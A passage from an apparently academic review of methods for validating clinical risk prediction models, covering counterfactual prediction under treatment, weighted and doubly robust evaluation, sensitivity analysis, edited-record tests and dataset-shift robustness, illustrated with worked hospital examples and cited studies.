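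This reply is right about what plain predictions mean, but it doesn't show that the alternative is more accurate. If the impression had not been charted, a researcher estimating the ward's risk without treatment would get 16%, slightly less accurate than the plain prediction. But the researcher would have to state the assumption that doctors acted only on what they recorded, and any doctor on the ward could say that this was false. Researchers can also calculate how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the decision.

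Plain predictions, which do not specify a treatment, remain the right choice for planning beds or budgets. For preventive drugs, predictions under a specified treatment are reasonable because effects measured in trials can replace some of the assumptions about why doctors prescribe. For intensive care drugs, a model that cannot distinguish insulin from potassium chloride should not guide treatment. A plain prediction is no substitute, because it does not estimate the patient's risk under a given treatment.

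## Validating predictions for treatments patients did not receive

Ordinary validation compares predictions with what happened under the care patients received. If a treatment works, a model that correctly predicts risk without the treatment therefore seems to overestimate risk. Hospital records contain outcomes without the treatment only for patients who did not receive it.

Testing a model on the untreated patients alone, as some researchers have done, gives biased results because doctors don't choose at random whom to leave untreated. Keogh and van Geloven (2023) show this in *Prediction under interventions*, where they call the method the subset approach. On the invented ward where doctors mostly treated the patients who looked ill, 25% of all patients would have died without treatment, but only 16% of the untreated patients died. A model that correctly predicted a 25% risk for everyone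 would therefore fail this test.

### One model, three tests

Suppose Hospital A has 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without. As before, it gives intensive care to 900 of the patients with asthma and 200 of those without, choosing at random within each group. Its model predicts a 7.4% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10.6% for the others.

Of the 100 asthmatics who did not receive intensive care, 20 died. Asthmatics had a 10% chance of not receiving it, so inverse probability weighting counts each of these 100 as 10 patients, and the 20 deaths become 200. Of the 800 other patients who did not receive intensive care, 96 died. Other patients had an 80% chance of not receiving it, so each of these 800 counts as 1.25 patients, and the 96 deaths become 120. If nobody received intensive care, we should expect 200 deaths per 1,000 asthmatics, compared with the model's prediction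 of 74, and 120 per 1,000 other patients, compared with its prediction of 106.

| Measure | All patients, actual care | Untreated patients only | Weighted to no intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 180 of 2,000 | 116 of 900 | 320 of 2,000 |
| Deaths the model predicted | 180 | 92 | 180 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Brier score | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.141 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where death counts as 1 and survival as 0. Lower scores are better.

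The model appears perfectly calibrated on the ordinary test. When it is tested on untreated patients, there are 26% more deaths than predicted, but the true figure is 78%. This test understates the error because asthmatics, for whom the model is most wrong, are half of the hospital's patients but only a ninth of the untreated ones.

The two models also rank differently in the two tests. A correct model of risk without intensive care would predict 20% for asthmatics and 12% for the others. It does worse than the hospital's model in the ordinary test (Brier score 0.090, AUROC 0.45) but better than the hospital's model in the weighted test (Brier score 0.133, AUROC 0.57).

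Even the correct model has a higher Brier score without intensive care than under actual care, because deaths become more common and so harder to predict. A higher score without intensive care is therefore weak evidence against a model. Comparing two models under the same care is more informative.

### The weighted measures

Let pᵢ be the predicted risk for patient i, and let wᵢ be one over that patient's chance of going untreated, given everything recorded that influenced the decision. The sums below include untreated patients only, while n counts all patients:

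Expected deaths without treatment = Σ wᵢYᵢ

Brier score = (1/n) Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ)²

AUROC = Σ wᵢwⱼ 1(pᵢ > pⱼ) / Σ wᵢwⱼ

The AUROC sums run over pairs in which patient i died and patient j survived, and 1(pᵢ > pⱼ) equals 1 if the model gave patient i the higher risk (a tie counts as half). At Hospital A, a pair of one asthmatic who died and one survivor without asthma counts as 10 × 1.25 = 12.5 pairs. For calibration, researchers compare the expected deaths with the sum of the predictions for all patients, then repeat the comparison within groups of patients with similar predicted risks.

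These measures require the test data to meet the same conditions as the data used to build such a model: no unmeasured confounding, consistency and positivity. Keogh and van Geloven advise estimating the weights in the test data, because the second hospital may choose different patients for treatment. Its records must also contain the reasons for treatment, including any that the model doesn't use.

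In *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson prove that the weighted measures are valid even if the model being tested has the wrong form or was not designed to predict untreated risk. They illustrate this with a simulated numerical outcome and two models, an ordinary one and one weighted to predict the outcome without treatment. When tested against recorded outcomes, the ordinary model had the smaller average squared error, 2.9 compared with 5.5. The true errors without treatment were 3.6 for the ordinary model and 1.0 for the other, and the weighted measure recovered both figures.

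Weights can also adjust the test to another hospital's mix of patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution*, which concerns outcomes known only for patients whom doctors tested, multiplies two weights. One is for the chance of having a known outcome, and the other is for how common such patients are at the new hospital. If only 20% of the new hospital's pneumonia patients had asthma, each of Hospital A's untreated asthmatics would count as 10 × 0.2/0.5 = 4 patients and each of the others as 1.25 × 0.8/0.5 = 2. The expected death rate without intensive care would be 13.6%. This calculation assumes that patients with the same recorded findings have the same untreated risk at both hospitals. That was false for Hospital C, where asthmatics had worse lungs.

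### Adding a model of the outcome

Weighting fails if researchers misjudge how doctors chose whom to treat. Researchers can instead use the untreated patients to model each patient's risk without treatment, then score the predictions against those estimates, but the result then depends on how accurate that model is.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, combine the two in what statisticians call a doubly robust estimator. They replace each patient's outcome with

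φᵢ = mᵢ + uᵢwᵢ(Yᵢ − mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the outcome model's estimate and uᵢ is 1 for untreated patients and 0 for treated ones. The last part corrects the outcome model by its errors on the untreated patients.

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts that Hospital A's asthmatics have a 10% risk of death without intensive care, or 100 deaths per 1,000. Among the 100 untreated asthmatics it predicts 10 deaths, but 20 occurred. Multiplying the 10 extra deaths by a weight of 10 adds 100 deaths, which brings the total to the correct 200. Now suppose the outcome model is right but the researchers use a weight of 5 instead of 10. The model predicts 200 deaths, and its prediction for the untreated patients matches the deaths that occurred, so the correction is zero whatever the weight. With both mistakes, the estimate is 100 + 5 × 10 = 150 instead of 200.

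Coston and colleagues tested the estimator on 100,000 synthetic cases with outcomes generated both with and without treatment. The treatment prevented 90% of bad outcomes. An ordinary model seemed better than a model of untreated risk when both were evaluated against the recorded outcomes, but it was actually worse. The doubly robust estimates came closest to the true values.

Boyer and colleagues tested their estimators with deliberately wrong supporting models. In their second simulation, the prediction model's true AUROC without treatment was 0.784, and the ordinary test gave 0.742. Weighting gave 0.782 with a correct model of treatment and 0.762 with a wrong one. The doubly robust estimate stayed at 0.782 or 0.783 when only one of its two supporting models was wrong. For the Brier score, the true value was 0.211, and weighting with the wrong treatment model gave 0.221, a larger error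 than the uncorrected estimate of 0.207.

### Few untreated patients and late treatment

If only 10 of Hospital A's 1,000 asthmatics had gone without intensive care, each would have to represent 100 patients. We would expect two deaths among the 10, and one extra death by chance would raise the estimate from 200 deaths per 1,000 to 300. If all 1,000 had received intensive care, as they would if the hospital followed a fixed rule, the test would be impossible.

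Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases where the decision is nearly certain, since nobody needs a risk score for them. This works for a tool that helps doctors with the remaining patients, but it doesn't help a hospital find out whether its rule is good.

Long-term predictions are also hard to validate because patients who are untreated at the start may begin treatment later. If a patient starts taking statins in year four, we cannot observe their outcome after ten years without statins. Keogh and van Geloven censor patients when they start treatment and correct for this with weights that multiply from visit to visit. A patient who remains untreated through ten visits, with a 10% chance of starting treatment at each, ends with a weight of about 3. If the chance at each visit is 50%, the weight is 1,024.

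They tested the method in simulations, where they could also generate a perfect test set in which everyone followed the stated treatment. For a correct model of risk without treatment, the weighted measures agreed with those from the perfect test set, but the subset approach gave a Brier score worse than that of predicting the average risk for everyone. For a second model, which overestimated risk, the subset approach gave a score better than that of predicting the average, when the true score was worse.

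Keogh and van Geloven then deliberately violated the method's assumptions. This biased the weighted measures, more noticeably for calibration than for ranking, but they were still less biased than the subset approach in 58 of 64 comparisons.

### What an unrecorded reason for treatment could do

A confounder missing from the records can bias a model and its test in the same way. If nobody on the ward had charted which patients looked ill, a model of risk without treatment would predict 16% instead of the true 25%. In the weighted test, every untreated patient would count as two, so the expected death rate would also be 16% and the model would appear perfectly calibrated.

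Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result would change if unmeasured confounding had a given strength. *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects* (2026) uses a version that needs only one number when the outcome is yes-or-no. This number is a ratio that compares patients with the same recorded traits. It divides the odds of the outcome that treated patients would have had without treatment by the odds for untreated patients. A ratio of 1 means no unmeasured confounding.

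Suppose we no longer know that Hospital A chose whom to treat at random within each group. At a ratio of 2, the 900 treated asthmatics would have had a 33% risk of death without intensive care, instead of 20%. Then 300 of them would have died, in addition to the 20 untreated patients who did die.

| Odds ratio | Asthma, risk without intensive care | No asthma, risk without intensive care | AUROC of Hospital A's model |
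|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 10.9% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 12.0% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 32.0% | 13.9% | 0.37 |

The model ranks patients worse than chance throughout this range, so that conclusion is fairly safe, but asthmatics' true risk is very uncertain. The model's prediction of 7.4% would be right only if the odds ratio were about 0.26. The treated asthmatics would then have had a 6% risk with or without intensive care, so intensive care would not have lowered their risk. A doctor can judge whether that is plausible more easily than they can judge an odds ratio.

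Choosing the range is the hard part. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) describes a common approach, in which researchers leave out a recorded variable and measure how much confounding this creates. The paper then expresses the possible unmeasured confounding as a multiple of that amount. On the ward, leaving out the charted impression would create an odds ratio of 2.7, because the treated patients' risk without treatment was 34% and the untreated patients' was 16%. If Hospital A's records lack a variable as important as the charted impression, a range that stops at 2 is too narrow.

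Researchers rarely report such analyses, according to *Addressing the Influence of Unmeasured Confounding in Observational Studies with Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024). They usually mention unmeasured confounding only as a limitation, and reporting guidelines don't specifically call for more.

### Checks against randomised trials

In a randomised trial, patients go untreated at random, so the control group represents everyone in the trial. Ordinary performance measures calculated in that group therefore give unbiased estimates of the model's performance without treatment. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that a trial also works where a hospital normally follows a fixed rule and weighting is impossible. The hospital could instead pause the treatment for everyone, but then it would have to reassign the staff who provide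 it.

Using only the control group discards the treated patients' data. Averaging the two groups' AUROCs gives a biased estimate, which can lead to choosing the wrong model if that model's scores are more closely related to how much each patient benefits from treatment. Chen and colleagues instead reweight the treated patients to resemble those who would and would not have had the outcome without treatment. They do this once using each patient's estimated untreated risk and once using the estimated treatment effect, then average the results with the control group's.

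A test of the method used data on 15,806 urinary infections. A laboratory had tested each patient's bacteria against several antibiotics, so the data showed whether the bacteria resisted the drug assigned to the patient in a simulated trial and whether they resisted the alternative. With samples of up to 1,000 patients, the method ranked competing models more accurately than using the control group alone did. Simple averaging ranked them less accurately.

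Chen and colleagues also used a real trial at Michigan with 1,518 discharged patients, some of whom received follow-up phone calls. The hospital wanted to know whether Epic's readmission model predicted better than the LACE index, an older score. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual method needed more than 1,000 patients, and the new one needed about 200. Needing fewer patients doesn't prove that a method is accurate, since simple averaging needed only about 500 and is biased. The urinary infection example is better evidence of the new method's accuracy.

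A weaker check compares a model's average predicted treatment effect with a trial's result, as Lyu and colleagues did for dexamethasone. A model could pass this check and still be bad at ranking individual patients by treatment effect.

### Results on real records

The newest application of Keogh and van Geloven's method shows that weighting can fail badly even with millions of patients. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* used the method for its weighted check, in which a few patients accounted for most of the weight. The researchers measured the problem with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted rows that would be as informative as the weighted data. One analysis of blood pressure drugs began with 9.9 million rows.

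| Prediction period | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,063,301 |
| 3 years | 71,239 |
| 5 years | 228 |
| 10 years | 1 |

One row had a weight of about 15 billion. Treatment changes during follow-up caused most of the loss of effective sample size. The weights for treatment at the start, used alone, left an effective sample of 3.6 million, while those for later changes left an effective sample of three rows at ten years. When the analysis let the effects of other variables depend on age, the effective sample rose, but only to 206.

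The researchers also repeated their main check using treatment effects that differed from the trial estimates, such as ones 10% or 20% larger or smaller. Calibration across the whole cohort hardly changed, but this offers limited reassurance because only about 7% of the people were taking blood pressure drugs at the start and 3% were taking statins. Among people taking these drugs, assuming a larger effect made the models seem to overpredict more, although the differences were small.

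Boyer and colleagues applied their estimators to 4,149 members of an American research cohort, of whom 288 had a heart attack or stroke, or died of heart disease. They compared an ordinary model with one weighted to predict risk without statins.

| Method of testing | Brier score, ordinary model | Brier score, weighted model | AUROC, ordinary model | AUROC, weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
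| No statins, outcome model | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| No statins, weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| No statins, doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.740 | 0.751 |

The weighted model does better on all three methods for risk without statins, while the ordinary model does slightly better on the ordinary test. The ordinary model also generally underestimated risk without statins. The three methods should give about the same figures if their supporting models are right, but the figures differ by more than chance would easily explain, so Boyer and colleagues conclude that at least one supporting model may be wrong.

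Keogh and van Geloven's own application was meant to help decide who should get a donated liver. They used records of 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list between 2014 and 2019, building their models on 70% of the data and testing them on the rest. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years.

| | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
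| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed risk divided by predicted risk | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.55 |

The models' predictions were right on average both with and without a transplant. The models could identify patients in danger without a transplant but were little better than guessing at who would do badly after one. That makes them adequate for giving livers to the patients in most danger, but less so for giving them to those who would gain most, because the gain also depends on the risk after a transplant. The test data came from the same source as the models' data, so the test would probably miss any bias from surgeons' unrecorded reasons for choosing patients.

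The oldest example is a study by Coston and colleagues of more than 30,000 calls to a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where the "treatment" was an investigation and the outcome was another call within six months. The ordinary model did better on the ordinary test, the two models did about equally well on uninvestigated calls, and the model of risk without investigation did better on the doubly robust test. Nobody could know the true answer, so the researchers also checked how well each model predicted which investigated cases ended with a child being placed outside the home. The model of risk without investigation had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary model. This supports the doubly robust result, although placement is itself a social worker's decision.

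Published validations of this kind have been rare. Keogh and van Geloven cite a 2021 review of 13 studies on prediction under intervention, none of which had assessed how well its predictions performed. The review predates both their paper and the one by Boyer and colleagues, so practice may have improved since.

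## Testing a model on altered records and altered populations

Weighted validation relies on untreated patients, and a hospital may have too few of them. Researchers can also test a model by changing the data they already have. They can edit a patient's record and see how the predicted risk changes, or change how common each kind of patient or decision is and recalculate the model's accuracy. The simplest versions of both tests need no data from another hospital, so researchers can run them before anyone uses the model elsewhere.

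### Kidney models that tied on the ordinary test

Training a neural network starts from random numbers, and a different start gives a slightly different network. Researchers usually treat such networks as interchangeable if they do equally well on held-out patients. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) checked this assumption on a model that estimates, every six hours, a patient's risk of acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. Using records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the researchers trained 15 versions of the model, with five random starts for each of three similar network designs. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for how common kidney injury is.

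Staff at these hospitals measure most patients' creatinine in the morning, as part of a broad routine panel. Patients who need closer watching often have extra measurements at other hours, with a smaller panel of seven tests. A creatinine result at 2 am therefore suggests that staff were worried about the patient, although kidney injury was about equally common at all times of day.

D'Amour and colleagues first moved all of a patient's entries in the test records by the same number of hours, so a morning test might become an evening one. Then they also deleted every blood test outside the seven-test panel. Neither edit changed the creatinine values, which doctors use to diagnose kidney injury.

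The models did worse on the edited records and their results varied more from model to model, especially after both edits. Two networks differed only in their random initialization, yet one changed its predictions far more than the other, and the edits moved them across their alarm thresholds mostly at different points in patients' stays.

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently on other data. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project had a different cause. It was true of the records, so retraining on them would not have helped. A network trained on the kidney data did not have to depend on the time of day, since a version trained without it did just as well on the ordinary test.

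The edits only roughly imitate a change in hospital routine. Kidney function varies over the day, and the deleted tests contained real information about patients' health, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. Some loss of accuracy was therefore unavoidable. The missing information explains much less of the disagreement between the networks, because it was missing for all of them.

Underspecification also means that a successful test applies only to the network tested, since another training run on the same data may produce a network that fails. Averaging several networks doesn't guarantee a better result, because some of them may behave badly. A hospital that retrains a sepsis model on its own patients, as four health systems did with version 2 of Epic's model, would have to repeat the test.

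### Made-up patients in critical condition

Changing the hour of a blood test should barely affect a model's prediction, but changing a healthy breathing rate to a dangerous one should affect it strongly. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested for the second effect in models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care readings.

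The researchers started with real patients from MIMIC-III who had survived and had healthy readings. They set one or more vital signs to critical values, usually for the whole 48 hours, and left the rest of the record alone. Most of the 177,507 made-up cases came from five patients. The researchers labelled the critical cases as deaths, so a model passed if its predicted risk was above its alarm threshold.

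| Model | Passed with one critical vital sign | Passed with several |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| Small neural network | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Larger neural network | 22.4% | 69.3% |

Overall, Pias and colleagues report that the mortality models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in their made-up cases. The larger network gave patients with very rapid breathing an average risk of 5%, below its alarm threshold of 22%. When six vital signs were all critically high, logistic regression gave every case a lower risk than the healthy patient it was based on.

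Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, so raising a reading by the same amount throughout a record always moves the predicted risk in the same direction. The model therefore cannot rate both very slow and very fast breathing as riskier than normal breathing, although both are dangerous. The predictions of a transformer, a newer type of neural network, responded to more of the critical values but still did not flag very slow breathing or high fever. Giving deaths more weight in training, or adding synthetic deaths, helped little.

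The labels are less reliable than the number of cases suggests, because two doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases and the researchers labelled the others using normal ranges from the medical literature. A patient with two days of very high blood sugar is in danger but might well survive with treatment in intensive care, so a model of factual risk could be right to predict a risk of death below 22%.

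The same paper's tests of a breast cancer model show how much such labels can differ from real outcomes. The researchers changed patients' tumours to grade 4, the fastest-growing, and labelled every resulting case as having low five-year survival. The model raised an alarm for only 6.7% of the cases made from survivors' records, which they considered insufficient. In the registry data behind the model, 2,362 of the 3,002 patients with grade 4 tumours (79%) survived for five years. If a model had raised an alarm for most of these patients, most of its alarms would have been false.

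It is also unclear whether the made-up patients could exist. By one measure of distance, the cases with several critical vital signs were 33.4 from the training data, compared with 12.4 for ordinary test patients. Somebody who breathes dangerously fast for two days while every other reading stays healthy must be very rare. Pias and colleagues reply that the cases represent conditions that could occur, and they suggest applying simple rules before the model to catch extreme readings. The results support this sensible suggestion, but they are much weaker evidence about how often a model would miss a dying patient on a real ward.

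### Making a patient look better

Researchers can also edit a record so that the patient appears to be recovering. *Vital Trace* (Qu and Färber, 2026) tested a system in which language models, guided by 21 written rules, predict whether an intensive care patient will soon need drugs for low blood pressure, help with breathing or support for the kidneys. The test used 1,000 stays from MIMIC-IV and 1,000 from eICU.

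The test used four kinds of edit. The first raised mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, to 75 mmHg if it was below 65. The second marked rising lactate as stable and capped it at 2.0. The third lowered creatinine that was high or rising, and the fourth moved low blood oxygen and rapid breathing to safer values. The predicted risk should fall after each edit.

With the best-performing language model, predicted risk fell in 85% of the checks on MIMIC-IV and 83% on eICU. When the same language model was used without the rules or the rest of the system, predicted risk fell in 71% and 70%, respectively.

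The higher figures partly measure whether the system applies its own rules. One rule raises a patient's instability score when mean arterial pressure is below 65, so changing the reading to 75 switches that rule off. The lower figures are better evidence of what a language model has learned about physiology by itself.

A system can also do well on this test and still predict badly. The highest score on eICU, 84%, came from a version using a medical language model whose average AUROC there was only 0.54. Its predictions usually changed in the expected direction, but they barely distinguished patients who would need treatment from those who would not.

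### Editing a number is not treating a patient

A drug that raises a patient's blood pressure from 60 to 75 may also change the heart rate, urine output and, some hours later, the lactate. Editing only the blood pressure in the record leaves those at their old values. The edited record describes someone with a nearly normal blood pressure and the lactate of a patient in shock. That person's risk may not be much lower than the original patient's.

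A model can fail the test because its predictions are accurate. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have raised lactate, and doctors have given many of them a drug to raise their blood pressure.

| Mean arterial pressure | Drug | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| 75 | No | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| 75 | Yes | 500 | 150 (30%) |

Suppose a model uses the pressure but has no information about the drug. It correctly predicts a 20% risk at a pressure of 60 and a 22.5% risk at 75, where 180 of the 800 patients died. Editing a record's pressure from 60 to 75 raises the predicted risk, because most patients with the better reading needed a drug to reach it.

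When the model includes the drug, the edit changes the predicted risk in the expected direction, but this change is still not a treatment effect. For an untreated patient, the edit lowers the predicted risk from 20% to 10%, and the 10% comes from patients whose pressure never needed correcting. To estimate the drug's effect on a patient with a pressure of 60, researchers would need the methods and assumptions for predicting risk under a specified treatment.

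An edit can still show how a model's formula behaves, even without any knowledge of causes. If changing the recorded time changes the predictions, the model uses the time. The most convincing edits leave the patient's condition unchanged, such as replacing a drug code with an equivalent one. The kidney model that failed to detect vancomycin at five other health systems had depended on a particular drug code from the start. Its developers could have discovered this at their own site by swapping the code and checking whether the predictions changed.

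If editing a patient's readings to imitate recovery raises the predicted risk, doctors should not use the score to judge whether treatment is working. This conclusion applies only to that use of the score, and it holds even if the model is perfectly accurate about usual care.

### Finding the worst plausible change in practice

Hospital C, which tests everyone's lactate, is hard to imitate by editing records because most models use the test result as well as the order, and nobody knows what the result would have been for untested patients. If a model used only the order, researchers could set it to "yes" in every record. An alternative is to leave the records unchanged and change how much weight each patient gets.

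Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, give a general method for this. Researchers first choose the variables whose distribution will stay fixed, z, such as age and whether the patient has the disease. They then choose what may change, w, such as whether doctors order a test. Everything else, including the test's result, continues to depend on z and w as it did before. The joint distribution splits into

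P(z) P(w | z) P(everything else | w, z)

and only the middle part, the hospital's ordering policy, changes.

The next step is to limit the change. Subbaswamy and colleagues do this by keeping a stated fraction of the patients in every group with the same z. If they keep half, no decision can become more than twice as common as before. In general, keeping a fraction 1/k means that no decision can become more than k times as common. The worst case is then

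Worst-case loss = Σ_z P(z) max_Q Σ_w Q(w | z) L(w, z), with Q(w | z) ≤ k P(w | z)

Here Q is the new ordering policy, and L(w, z) is the model's average loss, such as its error rate, for patients with those values. When w is a single yes-or-no decision, the answer is to make whichever decision has the higher loss k times as common in each group, capped at 100% of the group.

At Hospital B, 100 of 1,000 patients had sepsis. Doctors ordered a lactate test for 70 of them and for 90 of the 900 patients without sepsis. A model that raises an alarm whenever a test is ordered would be wrong about the 30 untested patients with sepsis and the 90 tested patients without it, an error rate of 12%. We can then keep the number of sepsis cases fixed and change the ordering policy.

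| Ordering policy | Untested patients with sepsis | Tested patients without sepsis | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital B | 30 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 12% |
| Worst case, k = 2 | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 24% |
| Worst case, k = 10 | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 100% |
| Hospital C | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 90% |

The worst case depends heavily on k. With k = 2, it is much too mild to warn anyone about Hospital C. With k = 10, it covers Hospital C, but the worst policy tests only patients without sepsis. No real hospital would do that, so a bad worst-case result may reveal little about how a model would perform at any hospital likely to use it.

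### A test with two real hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a sepsis model trained on 278,947 emergency visits to one American hospital. They kept patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let the rate of test ordering vary. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first, so it provided a real example of this change.

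The evaluation used 10,000 held-out patients from the first hospital to find the subset of each size on which the model performed worst. In the subset containing 39% of these patients, 23% had the test, the same share as at the second hospital. The model's estimated accuracy on that subset was about the same as its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

This is good evidence that the method can work, though it comes from one model and two related hospitals. High accuracy was also easy to achieve. Only 2.1% of the visits involved sepsis, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been about 98% accurate.

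As the worst subsets got smaller, the link between having sepsis and having the test got weaker. The model would therefore do worse at hospitals that test widely than at ones that test selectively, a milder form of what happens when Hospital B's model is used at Hospital C. But doubling the ordering rate caused only a small loss in performance, and the model beat qSOFA, a simple bedside score, in all of the subsets. The performance of a second model, trained to be stable when ordering changed, fell less, but the difference was clear only in subsets containing the worst tenth of patients or fewer.

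The result depends on which variables researchers hold fixed. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let the whole mix of patients vary, the subset where the model performed worst had a very different age distribution, so a hospital that wanted to know about test ordering would have learned about age instead.

Subbaswamy and colleagues describe several limits of the method. It can change how often something happens in the data, but it can't evaluate a situation that never occurs there, so researchers can't use emergency department records to test how a model would perform in intensive care. Evaluating small subsets requires a lot of data. With too little, the estimate may average out high error rates in rare groups and make the worst case look better than it is. To interpret the result as the effect of a new ordering policy, researchers also need records of whatever influenced both the orders and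 what happened to patients afterwards.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, instead write the ordering policy as a formula and limit how far the numbers in it can shift. One such shift multiplies every patient's odds of having a test by the same factor. At Hospital B, multiplying the odds by four would result in tests for about 90 of the 100 patients with sepsis and 277 of the 900 others, and an error rate of 29%. This rules out the implausible hospital that tests only patients without sepsis, because every patient's odds of being tested move in the same direction.

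Real policies have many such numbers, so checking every combination would take too long. The method instead approximates the loss near the current policy with a quadratic function and looks for that function's highest point. The approximation is reliable only for fairly small changes to the policy.

Both methods also depend on the chosen loss. Dividing the odds of a test by four would reduce Hospital B's error rate from 12% to 9%, but the model would miss 63 of the 100 patients with sepsis instead of 30. An error rate gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, though few doctors would consider them equally bad.

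### Estimating accuracy at a particular hospital

A hospital considering a model has its own patient records, so it doesn't have to plan for a worst-case patient population. But it may lack the outcomes needed for an ordinary test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* estimates a model's error when the new hospital lacks these outcomes and the original hospital has them only for patients whom doctors chose to test.

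The combined method corrects for both the mix of patients and the missing tests. Researchers first use the tested patients at the original hospital to model the expected size of the prediction error for each kind of patient, μ(x). They then average μ(x) over the new hospital's patients and correct this average using the errors that μ(x) makes on the tested patients, weighted to account for both problems. This correction serves the same purpose as the one in a doubly robust test of untreated risk.

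The researchers first simulated outcomes for real patients from the eICU database so that they had a correct answer for comparison. They made older patients more likely to have the outcome and less likely to have a recorded result. The combined method had the smallest bias at all three new hospitals, whose patients differed from the original hospital's in age and ethnicity. Its advantage was less consistent when the researchers also counted random variation in the estimates. Correcting only for the mix of patients did about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for the missing tests did about as well at another.

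They then used four real laboratory outcomes, including signs of strain on the heart. For that outcome, at two of the three hospitals, ignoring the difference in patients gave a significantly lower estimate of the model's error than the combined method did. The simulations make the combined estimate more believable, but nobody could check it because untested patients had no results.

Further simulations were designed to violate the method's assumptions. Every method became biased when an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and outcomes, and also when similar patients had different outcomes at the new hospital.

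A different treatment policy can cause that change in outcomes. Hospital B has the same mix of pneumonia patients as Hospital A, so the method would estimate the same error for both. It would not reveal that the pneumonia model badly underestimates the risk of Hospital B's asthmatics, who rarely get intensive care.

### Dividing a loss between patients and outcomes

Once a new hospital has recorded outcomes, researchers can investigate why a model did worse there. The hospital may have more of the patients for whom the model was always poor. For example, a model might make more errors on older patients, and the new hospital might have more of them. Alternatively, the same kinds of patients may have different outcomes at the new hospital.

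| | Younger patients | Older patients | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients, original hospital | 80% | 20% | |
| Error rate, original hospital | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Share of patients, new hospital | 50% | 50% | |
| Error rate, new hospital | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |

The error rate rose by 9.5 percentage points. Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of each kind of patient at the original and new hospitals, and let L_old(x) and L_new(x) be the model's error rates for them. Then

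Change in error = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] L_old(x) + Σ q(x) [L_new(x) − L_old(x)]

The first sum is the effect of changing the mix of patients while keeping the original error rates. With half the patients older, those rates would give an overall error rate of 12.5%, so the change in mix accounts for 4.5 points. The second sum is the remaining 5 points, which come from the higher error rate among older patients.

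However, the split depends on the order of the calculation, and both orders are arithmetically correct. If we change the error rates first and keep the original patients, the overall rate rises from 8% to 10%, so the changed outcomes account for only 2 points and the change in patients for 7.5.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2026), in *Diagnosing model performance under distribution shift*, compare outcomes on a mix of patients that the hospitals share, which avoids having to choose an order. Each kind of patient gets a weight proportional to p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], which is small if either hospital has few such patients. In the example, the shared mix is 68% younger and 32% older. The calculation first changes the patient mix from the original to the shared one, then changes the outcomes, then changes the patient mix to the new hospital's.

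*Why did the model fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among several contributors. The method averages each cause's contribution over every possible order in which the causes could be added.

| Method | Due to different patients | Due to different outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Change patients first | 4.5 points | 5.0 points |
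| Change outcomes first | 7.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Average of both orders | 6.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Shared mix of patients | 6.3 points | 3.2 points |

The last two methods give nearly the same result here, but they have different advantages. The shared mix does not require an estimate of how the model would have performed at the original hospital on kinds of patients that hospital never treated. If the new hospital treats people over 90 and the original did not, no calculation can show whether the model would also have failed on them at the original. The shared-mix method attributes errors on such patients to the difference in patients between the two hospitals.

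Averaging over orders also works for more than two causes if researchers have a causal graph and data on its variables. Pneumonia patients with asthma die at the same rate at Hospitals B and C, so dividing the loss between patients and outcomes gives the same answer for both. If the records include intensive care, the method could distinguish the two hospitals. It would attribute the loss at Hospital B to its treatment policy and the loss at Hospital C to worse outcomes among patients who received the same treatment.

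A drop in performance attributed to "different outcomes" can also come from a different definition of the outcome. The Boston sepsis network did worse in Berlin, which may be partly because the researchers labelled sepsis differently there. These methods would count that as a change in outcomes even if the patients fared the same.

### Choosing a test

The tests require different data, and a good result on one is compatible with a bad result on another.

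| Test | Data needed | Failure it can detect | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
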